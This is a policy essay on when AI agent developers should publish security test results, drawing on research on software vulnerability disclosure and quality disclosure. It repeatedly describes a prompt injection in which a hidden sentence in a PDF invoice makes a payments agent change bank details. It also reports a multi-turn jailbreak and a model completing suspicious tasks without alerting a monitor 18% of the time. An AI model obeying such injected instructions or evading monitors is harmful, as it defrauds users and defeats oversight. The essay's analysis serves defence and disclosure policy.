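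If a flaw has no fix, exposure lasts equally long whether or not it is published, so publication can reduce losses only through the precautions people take. If those precautions prevent half of the losses, attacks can double before publication does net harm. If they prevent a tenth, attacks can rise by only about 11%.

The example also assumes that some fraudsters already know the trick. If none do and none would have found it, secrecy doesn't harm customers and publication can only add to their losses. So a developer deciding what to publish needs an honest estimate of how likely criminals are to know already, but it has an incentive to conclude that they don't, because that would justify secrecy.

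### What happened after researchers published software flaws

Some direct evidence on attack rates comes from ordinary software. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used 14 honeypots, decoy computers that have no legitimate users, so attacks are easy to recognise. They matched the traffic against known attack patterns for 328 randomly chosen flaws, in nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003. Each flaw was secret, public without a patch, or public with one, and many changed status during the study.

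One study estimated that publishing a flaw added 0.74 attacks per computer per day, and that patching a flaw that was already public removed 0.48. To estimate the effect of publication, it compared changes in attacks on published flaws with changes for flaws that were still secret.

Both averages appear to contain a sign error. Between two of the periods, attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 to 0.28 per computer per day, but the calculation treats this as a rise. Correcting the error reduces the estimated effect of publication to about 0.25 and leaves almost no effect from patching.

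Arora and colleagues put more weight on regressions that compare each flaw with itself over time. In the simplest regression, publication added about 0.11 attacks per computer per day, and a patch added another 0.17. When they also allowed for the time since each event, they found that attacks jumped after publication and then faded, and that known flaws attracted far fewer attacks once they had a patch. Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks, so a few flaws can change all of these estimates. The study gives decent evidence that publication brings more attacks at first, but not a reliable value for m. Honeypots also miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation, such as an altered invoice from a firm's own timber supplier.

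Patches can also help attackers. The average time to the first attack was 16 days when a flaw became public with a patch and 40 days when it became public without one. Arora and colleagues think attackers study the patch to learn how the flaw works. Developers of hosted agents have an advantage because they can change the agent on their own servers without sending the change to anyone.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, a later study with much more data, compares flaws that their discoverers announced to everyone at once (full disclosure) with flaws disclosed through limited channels. It uses 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, according to a summary published by LSE. After full disclosure, attacks began sooner and spread to more of the firms, but they also ended sooner, and the total number of attacks was about the same.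 The effect was larger when many other flaws were being reported, which suggests that attackers took advantage of overworked defenders.

In the example, those results put m close to 1 over the whole life of a flaw, although the early attacks may do more damage because fewer customers have protected themselves. However, the study compares two ways of disclosing a flaw, so it doesn't show what would have happened if the discoverer had told nobody.

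There is also evidence that disclosure shortens exposure. Arora and colleagues cite earlier work by members of their group, which found that software makers released patches sooner when a flaw became public early. They also cite a study in which software makers lost market value after a disclosure, which would explain the faster patches. The security researcher Eric Rescorla, however, argued that finding flaws improved software too little to justify disclosing them. He also found that many users still hadn't taken adequate precautions weeks after they could have learned of a flaw. If the agent's customers are equally slow, r will be small.

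### Coordinated disclosure

Security researchers have a standard compromise called coordinated disclosure. Whoever discovers a vulnerability reports it privately to the developer, then publishes it once a fix is ready or a time limit has passed.

In the payments example, a three-month deadline might get the weakness fixed as quickly as public anger would, while attacks stay at 50 a month. The total loss would then be $600,000, a third of the loss under immediate publication and a quarter of the loss under secrecy.

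Most of this benefit comes from the deadline. Without one, the developer can keep asking for more time while the flaw stays secret. With a very short one, customers may be exposed before a fix exists, or the developer may rush out a bad fix. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models a public body that sets the deadline knowing it will influence how quickly and how well the developer writes the fix. Arora and colleagues report the main result of an earlier version of the paper, that neither permanent secrecy nor instant disclosure is best.

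The delay puts the bookkeeper at risk, because the building firm's agent remains exposed for three months without any warning. The developer could reduce that risk by advising customers to turn on approval for new bank details without explaining why. A fraudster might guess the reason but would still have to work out the attack.

### Which software lessons carry over to agents

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned AI researchers against borrowing conclusions from the debate over disclosing software flaws. They argue that disclosure often helps defenders of software because four things tend to be true: programmers can write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, it reaches users quickly, and attackers could probably have found the flaw themselves. For AI research, they tentatively conclude that publication will do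 more harm than good in a significant share of cases. Their paper is about research that criminals could misuse, such as text generators, rather than weaknesses in AI products, but the same four conditions are useful for checking how far the software evidence applies to agents.

The condition that agents most clearly fail is that the flaw can be completely patched. Developers can make prompt injection less likely to succeed, but the model still processes its instructions and a stranger's invoice as one body of text. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a similar problem with locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key. Locksmiths accused the researcher of being irresponsible, since the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system.

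They also discuss criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is too useful to give up. The payments agent is vulnerable in much the same way, because it must read documents from outsiders to be useful.

Hosted agents can be fixed faster than locks. A locksmith has to visit every building, but an agent's developer can retrain the model or add a filter for all its customers overnight. Fixes can be slower when one company makes the model and another builds the agent, since each may wait for the other to act. It was still unsettled in January 2026 how patching an agent differs from patching ordinary software, and NIST asked the industry about it that month.

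Whether attackers would find a weakness anyway depends on how skilled they are. Competition entrants have succeeded against every leading model, which suggests that skilled people can find weaknesses without a developer's report. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that publication matters most to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use an attack but not to discover it. They also think researchers should consider all wrongdoers, not just the most capable. Publishing the exact text of a working invoice attack would presumably help many more people than a general account of how such attacks work, because anyone can paste text into a PDF, while using the general account generally takes some skill and patience.

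So agents partly meet two of the four conditions, meet one quite well and fail the other. For a weakness that a developer can't fully fix, the case for publication depends mostly on what customers will do with the information.

Defenders can do a good deal by giving a system only the access it needs for its task, a principle security engineers call least privilege. The building firm could limit its agent to existing suppliers and require a person to enter any new bank details. That would stop the hidden sentence and every reworded version of it, which no filter is guaranteed to do. But these restrictions take up some of the bookkeeper's time every week, and the firm is more likely to accept them if somebody has published a reason for them.

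### Attacks that work on many agents

A prompt injection that works on one company's model can also work on a rival's, because models from different companies have learned to follow instructions in similar ways. A flaw in one accounting program, by contrast, usually doesn't exist in a rival's program.

CAISI and its partners took successful attacks from the indirect prompt injection competition and tried them on other models and in other scenarios. Some families of attack were "universal", meaning they worked on many models and in many scenarios.

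This creates a problem for coordinated disclosure, especially since attacks that beat robust models tend to beat weaker ones too. Suppose a leading developer discovers an attack on its agent, fixes the vulnerability and publishes the details. Its customers are now fairly safe, but the attack may still work on weaker agents whose developers heard about it at the same time as the criminals. This is more likely to happen when the publishing developer's agent is more secure. The developer should therefore warn other developers privately before it publishes, as software researchers do when several products share a flaw. That is harder with agents, because nobody has a full list of the products an attack might work on, and the developer would be doing unpaid work for its competitors.

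A published test set is also likely to lose its usefulness quickly. Suppose a developer releases the 500 altered invoices it uses for testing. Other developers can train their models to resist all 500 and then report a perfect score, but a criminal only has to write a different invoice. The tester can keep most of the set private and replace the published part regularly, which resembles Swire's advice to move the pits.

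The same applies to detectors. Shevlane and Dafoe describe Grover, a system that could write and detect fake news. When its developers removed the articles that the detector caught, the rest were harder to detect unless the detector was trained on many of them. A fraudster with a copy of a developer's injection detector could similarly rewrite each invoice until it passed.

A developer that keeps its safeguards secret can also hide that they are poor. Swire expected companies with market power to conceal more about their systems than is good for society. Publishing attack success rates with and without the safeguards mostly solves this problem, because readers learn how well the safeguards work without learning how to evade them.

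### What to publish and when

Shevlane and Dafoe observe that researchers can choose how much to release, from basic findings to detailed results, code and data, and finally tools that anyone can use. Security assessments offer a similar range. The table lists the material from least to most dangerous.

| Material | What an attacker gains | What others gain | When to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rates, with counts and test conditions | A rough idea of which product or surface is weakest | Buyers can compare products and choose settings | Immediately |
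| Testing procedure, without the test examples | Hints about what nobody tested | Researchers can judge the test and build a similar one | Immediately |
| A weakness without a fix | A promising place to look | Customers can restrict the agent | A general warning immediately, details after a fix or a deadline |
| A working attack | A tool that takes little skill to use | Other developers can check their own agents | Privately to those developers first, and publicly only once it has stopped working widely |

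Even the material that is safest to publish can help an attacker a little. If a developer reports that 15% of attacks through PDF invoices succeed but only 1% of those in plain emails, a fraudster will choose PDFs. If the report shows that nobody tested calendar invitations, the fraudster may start there. But anyone with a subscription to the agent could learn roughly the same in a few days of testing, while a building firm that uses the agent is unlikely to run any tests. Publishing the rates therefore helps the firm much more than the fraudster.

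The developer has a harder decision about a weakness it can't fix, because there may never be a safe time to publish the details. A deadline is still useful, since without one the developer could stay silent for years by saying it is working on a fix. When the deadline passes, the developer could publish which tools and settings are affected, how often the attack works and which restrictions stop it, but withhold the attack's exact wording.

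California's law already lets developers redact published documents to protect cybersecurity. Under this ranking, cybersecurity would often justify redacting the text of an attack, but almost never the number of attempts or successes.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI recently faced a similar decision about a much more dangerous discovery. In a joint statement on December 5, they announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

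The companies did disclose that the weaknesses exist and that the remedy is to move to newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. They plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Withholding the methods makes sense here because organisations will need months or years to adopt the fix, and they can start without knowing how the attack works. Publishing the details would probably increase attacks much more than precautions.

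Anthropic had been more open in July, when it published two attacks that affected no systems in use and so put nobody's data at risk. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a newer digital signature scheme, and another on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES.

Partial disclosure still has drawbacks. Outsiders cannot check the companies' claim that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets before the joint statement. It is less clear why the discovery dates need to stay secret. They might show something about how quickly the companies' models are improving, but they would also let outsiders judge whether the companies told the government as promptly as they say.

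An agent developer could take the same basic approach, telling customers that a weakness exists and which setting protects them without publishing the hidden sentence that exploits it. The developer would have less justification than the cryptographers for withholding numbers, because readers can learn almost nothing about how to write an attack from its success rate.

### Legal protection for outside testers

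All of this depends on someone finding the weakness and being free to report it. Outside researchers have done much of that work, as they did for Perplexity's browser agent, but they have limited legal protection.

A researcher who emails altered invoices to their own test account harms nobody, but may still be breaking the developer's terms of use, and the developer could close the account or threaten to sue. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't bind private companies. Copyright law can also restrict people who publicise flaws in some security products. Swire argued in 2001 that the law's exception for security research was much too narrow.

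The new state AI laws do little to protect security researchers. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviews ten bills in seven states, including four that have become law in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills don't make researchers liable for anything, but none includes a safe harbour (protection from punishment for people who follow certain rules) for good-faith, authorised research that uses a leading AI model.

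Disclose.io worries mainly about researchers who use AI models to test other systems. A developer with a legal duty to plan for AI-assisted cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking, even from someone with permission to test the system. Disclose.io presents this as an inference, and developers were already refusing such requests before the bills existed. The added reason to refuse could still matter for agent security, because automated attackers now do much of the testing. If a researcher's model refuses to write hidden instructions, the resulting test may be weaker than an attack by a criminal whose model has no such limits.

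Connecticut's law comes closest to addressing this. It defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation or beyond the access granted, so an authorised test doesn't count as one. However, the definition only excludes authorised tests from the risks a developer must plan for. It doesn't stop the developer from treating the researcher as an attacker and closing their account.

A publication requirement could include a safe harbour for researchers who test agents. It might protect those who test only their own accounts, stop if they come across someone else's data, report to the developer first and wait a fixed period before publishing. It would have to define "their own accounts" carefully, because an agent can affect people and systems outside them. For example, a researcher's hidden instruction could make the agent email a real supplier who never agreed to take part in the test.

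## How disclosure affects testing incentives and competition

In theory, competition can force firms to reveal how good their products are without a publication rule, but in practice it often fails to. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that firms can face this pressure because buyers assume the worst of any firm that stays silent. If this worked for AI agents, buyers would avoid developers that published no test results, those developers would soon start publishing, and no rule would be needed. The reasons it often fails also help to predict how developers would respond to a rule.

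### How silence should unravel

Suppose each developer's agent has a security score, and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its own score and can prove it for free. Buyers pay in proportion to the score they expect.

If every developer stays silent, buyers expect the average score, 50. Developers above 50 would earn more by publishing, so they publish. Buyers then know that the hidden scores lie between 0 and 50, and they pay for an average of 25. Developers above 25 publish next, which lowers the average of the rest to 12.5. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing.

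*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews studies of disclosure, mainly in healthcare, education and finance. It reports that unravelling, in which firms disclose voluntarily because buyers assume the worst of those that don't, often does not occur. It has not occurred among AI agent developers either, since most of them publish no safety results.

### When publishing has a price

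In 1983 the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure to the argument. Suppose publishing costs a developer 10, measured on the same scale as the scores, and let t be the score at which a developer is indifferent between publishing and silence. If it publishes, it keeps t − 10. If it stays silent, buyers cannot distinguish it from any other developer between 0 and t, so they expect the average, t/2. Therefore

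t − 10 = t/2, which gives t = 20.

Developers below 20 don't publish, and buyers value each of them at 10. The threshold is always twice the cost, so nobody publishes once the cost reaches 50.

For an agent developer, publishing the report may be a greater burden than writing it. Rivals may copy the testing methods it describes, and a customer's lawyer may quote its results in court.

Buyers in this example judge silent developers correctly on average, because they know that those developers have poor security. If a law made the bottom fifth publish, each of those developers would pay 10, and buyers would learn only which of them were worst. If developers stayed silent mainly because publishing was expensive, the case for a mandate would be fairly weak.

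### When buyers cannot tell who has tested

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold even information whose release would not affect their firms' future earnings. One answer is that outsiders don't know whether managers have any information to release.

Suppose there are 200 developers, of which 100 have tested their agents and 100 have not. Publishing is free again, but a developer cannot prove that it has no results. The untested agents have an average score of 50. The tested ones are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so t of them score below t, with an average of t/2. If those t developers stay silent, the silent group has 100 + t members, and buyers expect its average score. A tested developer at the threshold is indifferent when that average equals its own score:

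(100 × 50 + t × t/2) ÷ (100 + t) = t.

Multiplying out gives t² + 200t − 10,000 = 0, so t is about 41.

About 41 of the 100 tested developers therefore hide their results. A developer with a score of 5 sells its agent as if it had scored 41, because buyers think it may not have tested. Untested developers lose out, since their agents are worth 50 on average but also sell as if they had scored 41. If only a tenth of developers were untested, the score below which developers hide their results would fall to about 24, because buyers would be more suspicious of silence.

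The bookkeeper is in much this position. When a developer publishes nothing about its payments agent, the bookkeeper can't tell whether the developer never tested for hidden instructions or tested and disliked the results. If buyers knew for certain who had tested, unravelling could start again, so a rule requiring developers to disclose only that they had run each test might lead them to publish many of the results too.

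Some firms withhold their results even when every firm has been tested. In 2011 Maricopa County, Arizona, began giving restaurants hygiene grades and let each restaurant choose whether to post its grade online. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade. Restaurants with worse results generally posted less often, as the theory predicts. However, among restaurants with an A, the better ones posted less often than the weaker ones. Bederson and colleagues think the best restaurants stayed silent partly to show that they didn't need to advertise their grade. A well-known agent developer might do the same, and buyers would struggle to tell whether it was confident in its results or hiding bad ones.

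### A reason not to test

If a law required developers to publish the results of every security test they complete, they could avoid publishing a bad result by not running the test.

The example of the 200 developers shows how strong this incentive can be. Without a rule, an untested agent sells as if it had scored 41. If its developer tests it, the agent has a 41% chance of scoring below 41, in which case the developer can hide the result and lose nothing. It has a 59% chance of scoring higher, and those higher scores average about 71. The expected gain from testing is therefore about 17, and a developer would pay up to that much for a test.

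Under the rule, buyers know that a developer that publishes no score has not tested, so they value its agent at 50. A test would also produce a score of 50 on average, and the developer would have to publish it. The expected gain from testing is zero, so no developer in this example would pay anything for a test.

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) analyses this problem in a fuller model, in which each firm can pay to learn how much harm its product causes. Under a mandate, knowing the risk still helps a firm set a better price, but the information is always worth less to the firm than under voluntary disclosure, so fewer firms test. If demand is linear, a firm under the mandate gains only half of what the information is worth to society, so it will test too little.

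The mandate also has advantages, because buyers learn the bad results as well as the good ones and no longer undervalue firms that have not tested. Polinsky and Shavell show that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can leave society better off, but they could not find a simple condition for when each does. In an earlier paper, *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), Shavell concludes that voluntary disclosure makes firms gather too much information and that sellers should have to disclose what they know. If firms test less under a mandate, part of the reduction might therefore be a saving on excessive testing.

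The additional tests under a voluntary system are less useful to the bookkeeper than they seem, because developers publish only the good results. The bookkeeper most needs to see the bad results, since those are the reason to turn on payment approval. Polinsky and Shavell briefly consider products that buyers can use more carefully, and expect that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure could still be better.

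The model also leaves out the main reason agent developers test, which is to find weaknesses and fix them. It treats a product's risk as already set when the firm measures it. When OpenAI's automated attacker got an agent to send a user's resignation, OpenAI used the finding to strengthen the agent. Under a publication rule, developers would still have good reason to look for such failures, especially if they could publish the results from both before and after the fix.

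Developers would more likely keep testing but call less of it a "security assessment". An engineer who sends altered invoices to a payments agent, for example, could describe the work as debugging. A law that covered all such informal testing would give developers too much paperwork, but they could avoid a law that covered only formal assessments by not holding any.

### Requiring the test as well

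The usual reply to the concern that mandatory disclosure discourages testing is to require developers to test as well as publish. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if the government could control testing perfectly, it should also require firms to disclose what they learn, but they doubt that regulators know enough to control testing that well. For example, US rules require bicycle makers to test their brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test how their products resist a flame for 30 minutes, but not for longer, and they don't have to test whether the smoke is toxic.

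A testing rule for agents could easily become narrow if it listed the attacks to try, because developers would train their models to resist those attacks. It would be better to require a certain amount of effort, such as 50 attempts by an adaptive attacker on every surface the product uses. A developer could still hire a weak attacker, but readers might notice if the report said who the attacker was.

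The regulator also has to find out whether a developer has run tests without disclosing the results. Polinsky and Shavell point out that a private auditor may be unable to do this, but a government can issue subpoenas and make people testify under oath. California used a subpoena to learn about many of OpenAI's incidents.

Making developers pay for the harm their agents cause would reduce the need for any of these rules. Under strict liability, a firm compensates its customers for harm however careful it was. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, buyers then have no reason to worry about the risk, and the price reflects it. If buyers can take precautions, and lose their compensation if they don't, the firm will want to publish even bad news. For example, a developer that had to refund diverted payments would want to tell the bookkeeper why approval matters.

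Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it was careless. In the model, this leaves firms with the same reasons to hide test results, because they take just enough care to avoid paying. Strict liability has limits too, because a small developer might go bankrupt after one widespread fraud, and many diverted payments might never be discovered.

A developer could also voluntarily offer refunds as a warranty. Dranove and Jin note that warranties usually cover narrow failures and are uncommon where customers can't judge what went wrong. A warranty might work for a diverted payment, which is a fairly clear failure, but a leaked document would be much harder to trace and price.

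### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

Los Angeles County's restaurant grade cards are one of the best-known tests of whether compulsory disclosure improves a product. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens, and the county voted for grade cards a month later. From January 1998, inspectors gave each restaurant a card based on its latest inspection. Cities within the county could decide whether to make restaurants display the card, and most required it within the year.

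In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie studied Los Angeles County's restaurant hygiene grade cards, using inspection records from 1996 to 1998 and the quarterly revenue of 13,544 restaurants. They also compared the county's hospital admissions for food-related illness with those in the rest of California and with admissions for other digestive disorders. They estimated that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5% and that admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%. A restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene before the cards, but afterwards an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B.

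The effects were almost as large where restaurants could choose whether to display the card, which is consistent with unravelling. However, Jin and Leslie warn that these restaurants may have expected display to become compulsory soon.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that the 20% figure does not hold up with better data. They also found that nearly 30 places around the world adopted grades after the original study, and that people cited the figure in 61% of the adoption debates they identified.

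The problem was a salmonella outbreak, caused mainly by contaminated eggs, that hit Southern California a few years before Los Angeles introduced its grade cards. Cases were already falling when the cards appeared. In neighbouring Orange County, which had no grade cards, the salmonella rate fell by about 41% in 1998, compared with about 20% in Los Angeles. Ho and colleagues applied the original method to Southern California counties that had not changed their grading policies and found the same "effect".

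Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the fall in Los Angeles was still pronounced compared with central and northern California, though not with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, the critics' answer, reports that the effect disappears if the comparison starts just two years earlier. The critics' argument seems stronger, because the decline began before the Los Angeles rule existed.

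Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so there is still reasonable evidence that customers responded to the grades and that restaurants' grades improved. The share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% at the start to 83% by 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project. However, Jin and Leslie had relied on the fall in illness to rule out the possibility that inspectors had become more lenient. Without that result, leniency could explain some of the improvement.

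A later study linked New York City's letter grades to fewer salmonella infections, according to Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018). So grades may prevent some illness, but Los Angeles is poor evidence that they do. Earlier work by Ho, cited by Ho and colleagues, found that New York's inspectors differed too much from one another for the grades to be reliable.

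Developers that assess their own agents have more reason to be lenient than a county inspector does. If a publication rule led every developer to report lower attack success rates, the next step would be to check whether customers were losing less money, since lenient grading could also lower the reported rates.

Los Angeles also avoided the problem of firms that choose not to test, because restaurants could not refuse an inspection. The cards were cheap, but the county carried out about 75,000 inspections in 2003. New York set aside $3.2 million for grading, raising its food safety budget by roughly 19%. A government that tested agents itself would face a similar expense and need staff who are much harder to hire than restaurant inspectors.

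### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

In December 1990 New York began publishing hospitals' death rates after heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing both in November of that year.

Several studies credited the report cards with the fall in death rates among New York's bypass patients, but the studies included only people who had the operation. A surgeon who turns away the sickest patients will have a lower death rate, even if those patients then die without surgery.

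Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) avoided this problem in *Is More Information Better?* by studying older people admitted with heart attacks, whether or not they had surgery, because report cards can change who gets a bypass but not who has a heart attack. The study compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states from 1987 to 1994, and used each patient's hospital care in the previous year to measure illness.

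After the report cards, bypass patients in the two states were about 4% to 5% less ill than expected from the trend elsewhere. Heart attack patients as a whole showed no such change. The share of heart attack patients who had a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13%, but all of the additional operations went to healthier patients.

Among the sicker patients, the rate of return to hospital with heart failure rose by about two percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. Deaths in this group also rose in one version of the analysis, but there was no clear increase in another. Hospital spending on heart attack patients rose by about 4%. The cards helped match patients with hospitals, since teaching hospitals treated a larger share of the severe cases, but Dranove and colleagues concluded that the overall effect was harmful, at least in the short run.

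Surgeons might avoid sick patients for several reasons. A surgeon can see risks that the official adjustment misses. A weak surgeon looks almost as good as a strong one if both treat only healthy people. And because each surgeon performs few operations, a couple of unlucky deaths can put a good surgeon at the bottom of the list.

More recent reviews are somewhat more favorable to public reporting. *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes* (Kelham, Wragg and Jones, 2019) describes the reviews of its effects on patients as mostly positive, though the underlying studies' results differ a lot. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) finds modest improvements in some outcomes, but also calls the avoidance of risky patients the most consistently documented side effect. In a survey cited there, 66% of New York heart surgeons said they would be less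 likely to perform a high-risk bypass, which counts in the published figures, than an equally risky operation that does not.

Some places have since excluded patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts can't pump enough blood, from the published death rates. Leivaditis and colleagues report that surgeons then became less risk-averse. But the public learns less about how hospitals treat some of their most vulnerable patients.

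An agent developer could similarly improve its figures by testing only emails and not PDF invoices. That would help nobody, and a report that listed every surface of the product and marked the untested ones would expose it. The developer could also make the agent refuse any invoice from a new supplier, which might be a sensible precaution or might leave the bookkeeper to do most of the work by hand. To tell which, buyers need to know how many ordinary tasks the agent completes, just as patients needed to know who was being refused surgery.

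### What rivals could copy

Publication could also let one developer benefit from another's work. If a developer spends a year building an automated attacker and then has to publish it, rivals can use it without doing that work. Customers gain at first because the rivals' agents become safer. But the next developer that considers building such a tool will expect to have to publish it too, and may decide not to build it.

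How much a published report helps rivals depends on what it must contain. A rival can learn little about how to build an attacker from knowing that one succeeded in 36 of 3,000 attempts. It could learn a good deal from the full attack library, and even more from the code that generates the library. In Verrecchia's model, if publishing the library cost the developer 30 and publishing the counts and test conditions cost 5, the threshold for voluntary publication would be 60 for the library and 10 for the counts and conditions. Requiring developers to publish "all testing materials" would probably produce more redactions and lawsuits than useful information.

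Testing procedures sometimes include another company's secrets. Anthropic used Gray Swan's automated attacker, for example, and Gray Swan could reasonably object if a law made its customers publish the tool. The customers could still name the tester and describe the attacks in general terms.

### Small developers and large ones

Testing costs about the same whether an agent has a thousand customers or a million. Suppose an outside assessment costs $150,000. A developer with $300 million in annual revenue would spend 0.05% of it on one assessment, while a developer with $1 million would spend 15%. If the law required a new assessment after every major update, and the smaller developer released four a year, it would spend 60% of its revenue on assessments. How often the law requires a new assessment could matter more to small developers than how long the report has to be.

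Wallsten and Lam found that only one response to the NIST consultation directly raised the effect of agent security rules on competition. ACT, a trade association for app developers, warned that guidance written with the largest technology companies in mind could exclude small ones. Wallsten and Lam take the concern seriously but do not think it is a major problem yet. Small developers may not have had time to write to NIST, so the number of responses raising the concern may be a poor measure of how much the rules would cost them.

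A voluntary system can hurt small developers too. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim model a market in which sellers can pay to have their quality certified. Once the best sellers do, buyers think less of those without a certificate, which can push out some good producers. Society can end up worse off than with no certification. A small developer with a secure payments agent could lose customers this way even without a disclosure law, because larger rivals could afford an outside test that it could not.

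Published results can also help newcomers. Dranove and Jin repeat the conventional view that good reviews in *Consumer Reports* were critical to Japanese carmakers' success in the United States in the 1970s, when few Americans knew the brands. A building firm has little reason to trust an unknown developer's payments agent over OpenAI's, but a much better result on the same test would give the firm a reason. The newcomer would benefit most if someone else paid for the test.

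### Standards that favour one design

Wallsten and Lam are more worried about the process of writing standards. Their main example is agent identity, or how an agent proves to other systems who it is and what it may do. Several companies want NIST to build on their approaches. Okta, which sells identity software, wants agents to have "first-class digital identities", while GoDaddy, which sells web domains, proposes a naming service based on domains. Every other firm would have to work with whichever design NIST chose, and the design's owner would gain a lasting advantage even if the standard were voluntary.

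For now, Wallsten and Lam are somewhat reassured by the variety of companies involved. These include model developers, cloud platforms and makers of monitoring tools, and none of these groups is concentrated enough for one firm to dictate the rules. But Wallsten and Lam expect certification schemes to create the same risk as identity standards.

A publication rule that named a particular test could discourage developers from competing on other ways to prevent the same harm. Suppose the official test measured only whether a model obeys hidden instructions. One developer might let its model be fooled fairly often but use ordinary software to block any payment to an account that isn't on an approved list. Its agent would score badly even though the user's money was safe. If the test instead counted payments to the wrong account, developers could compete over how to prevent them.

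### The firm that reports most

Large buyers already put some pressure on developers to publish. In February 2026 VentureBeat compared what three companies had disclosed about prompt injection. Only Anthropic had broken down its attack success rates by surface, safeguards and number of attempts, while OpenAI had given benchmark scores and Google had described an improvement over earlier models. VentureBeat advised security teams to ask every supplier for figures by surface and to count a missing answer as a risk. Unravelling depends on buyers treating silence this way, and it may work for a bank that can delay a large contract until it gets an answer.

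The same article also shows why a developer might regret being open. Its most alarming figures about Claude Opus 4.6 came from Anthropic itself. Attacks on the weakest surface had a 78.6% breach rate by the 200th attempt, and in one test the model completed suspicious tasks without alerting a monitor 18% of the time. The other two companies had published no comparable figures for the article to use. VentureBeat praised Anthropic for setting "a new baseline", but a hurried reader could easily conclude that Claude was the least secure of the three.

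OpenAI was not completely protected by staying silent. VentureBeat also reported that Promptfoo, an outside testing company, had tried to get GPT-5.2 to break its own rules. Promptfoo's success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when it spread the attack over several messages. Outsiders are less likely to test a little-known payments agent this way.

The theory of unravelling leaves out this penalty because it assumes that buyers know how quality varies across the market. Suppose buyers who have seen no figures guess that about 1% of attacks succeed against any agent, when the true average is 20%. An agent with a 5% rate is much better than average, but publishing that rate would make it look five times worse than buyers had assumed. Its developer will probably not publish, and neither will developers whose agents have higher rates, so buyers will keep their mistaken guess.

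A mandate that made all developers publish at once could correct buyers' guess that developers who don't publish are safer. A developer's 5% failure rate, for example, would then appear next to rates of 15% and 30% and become a selling point. But a rival could still report 1% from an easier test, and the more careful developer would lose customers unless buyers could see how the tests differed.

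## How a register of agent security tests could work

Two developers can use the same test and still publish figures that aren't comparable if one runs it once and the other runs it eight times and publishes the best result. A public register would require developers to record each run before starting it, so the other seven runs would be visible.

### The best of eight

Suppose attacks on the payments agent succeed 10% of the time, and its developer runs eight independent tests of 100 attempts each. The results will vary by chance. The standard error, which measures the typical size of that variation, is

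√(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points.

The lowest of eight results is on average about 1.42 standard errors below the true rate, so the developer's best test will show a success rate of about

10% − 1.42 × 3 points ≈ 5.7%.

(This assumes the results follow a bell curve. The exact figure is 5.9%.) The developer can publish only that test and accurately describe the attacker, the settings and the number of attempts. Every statement will be true, but the agent will look much safer than it is. If the developer published all eight tests, readers would have results from 800 attempts, with a standard error of only about one percentage point.

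Something similar happened on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by asking people to choose between two anonymous answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that the site let some companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The winning score probably owed something to luck, although some versions were presumably better than others and a company is entitled to release its best one. Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for the rival developer Cohere, want the site to publish every score permanently.

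A developer can also change the test between runs. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested in 2,430 different ways whether language models show anchoring, the human habit of letting an arbitrary number influence an estimate. Depending on the model, the prompt and other choices, the result was a strong human-like bias, no bias or a bias in the opposite direction. Vaccaro points out that another run takes seconds and costs pennies. Agent developers therefore have far more room to search for a flattering figure than a drug company, which has to recruit more patients for each new attempt.

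### Proposals so far

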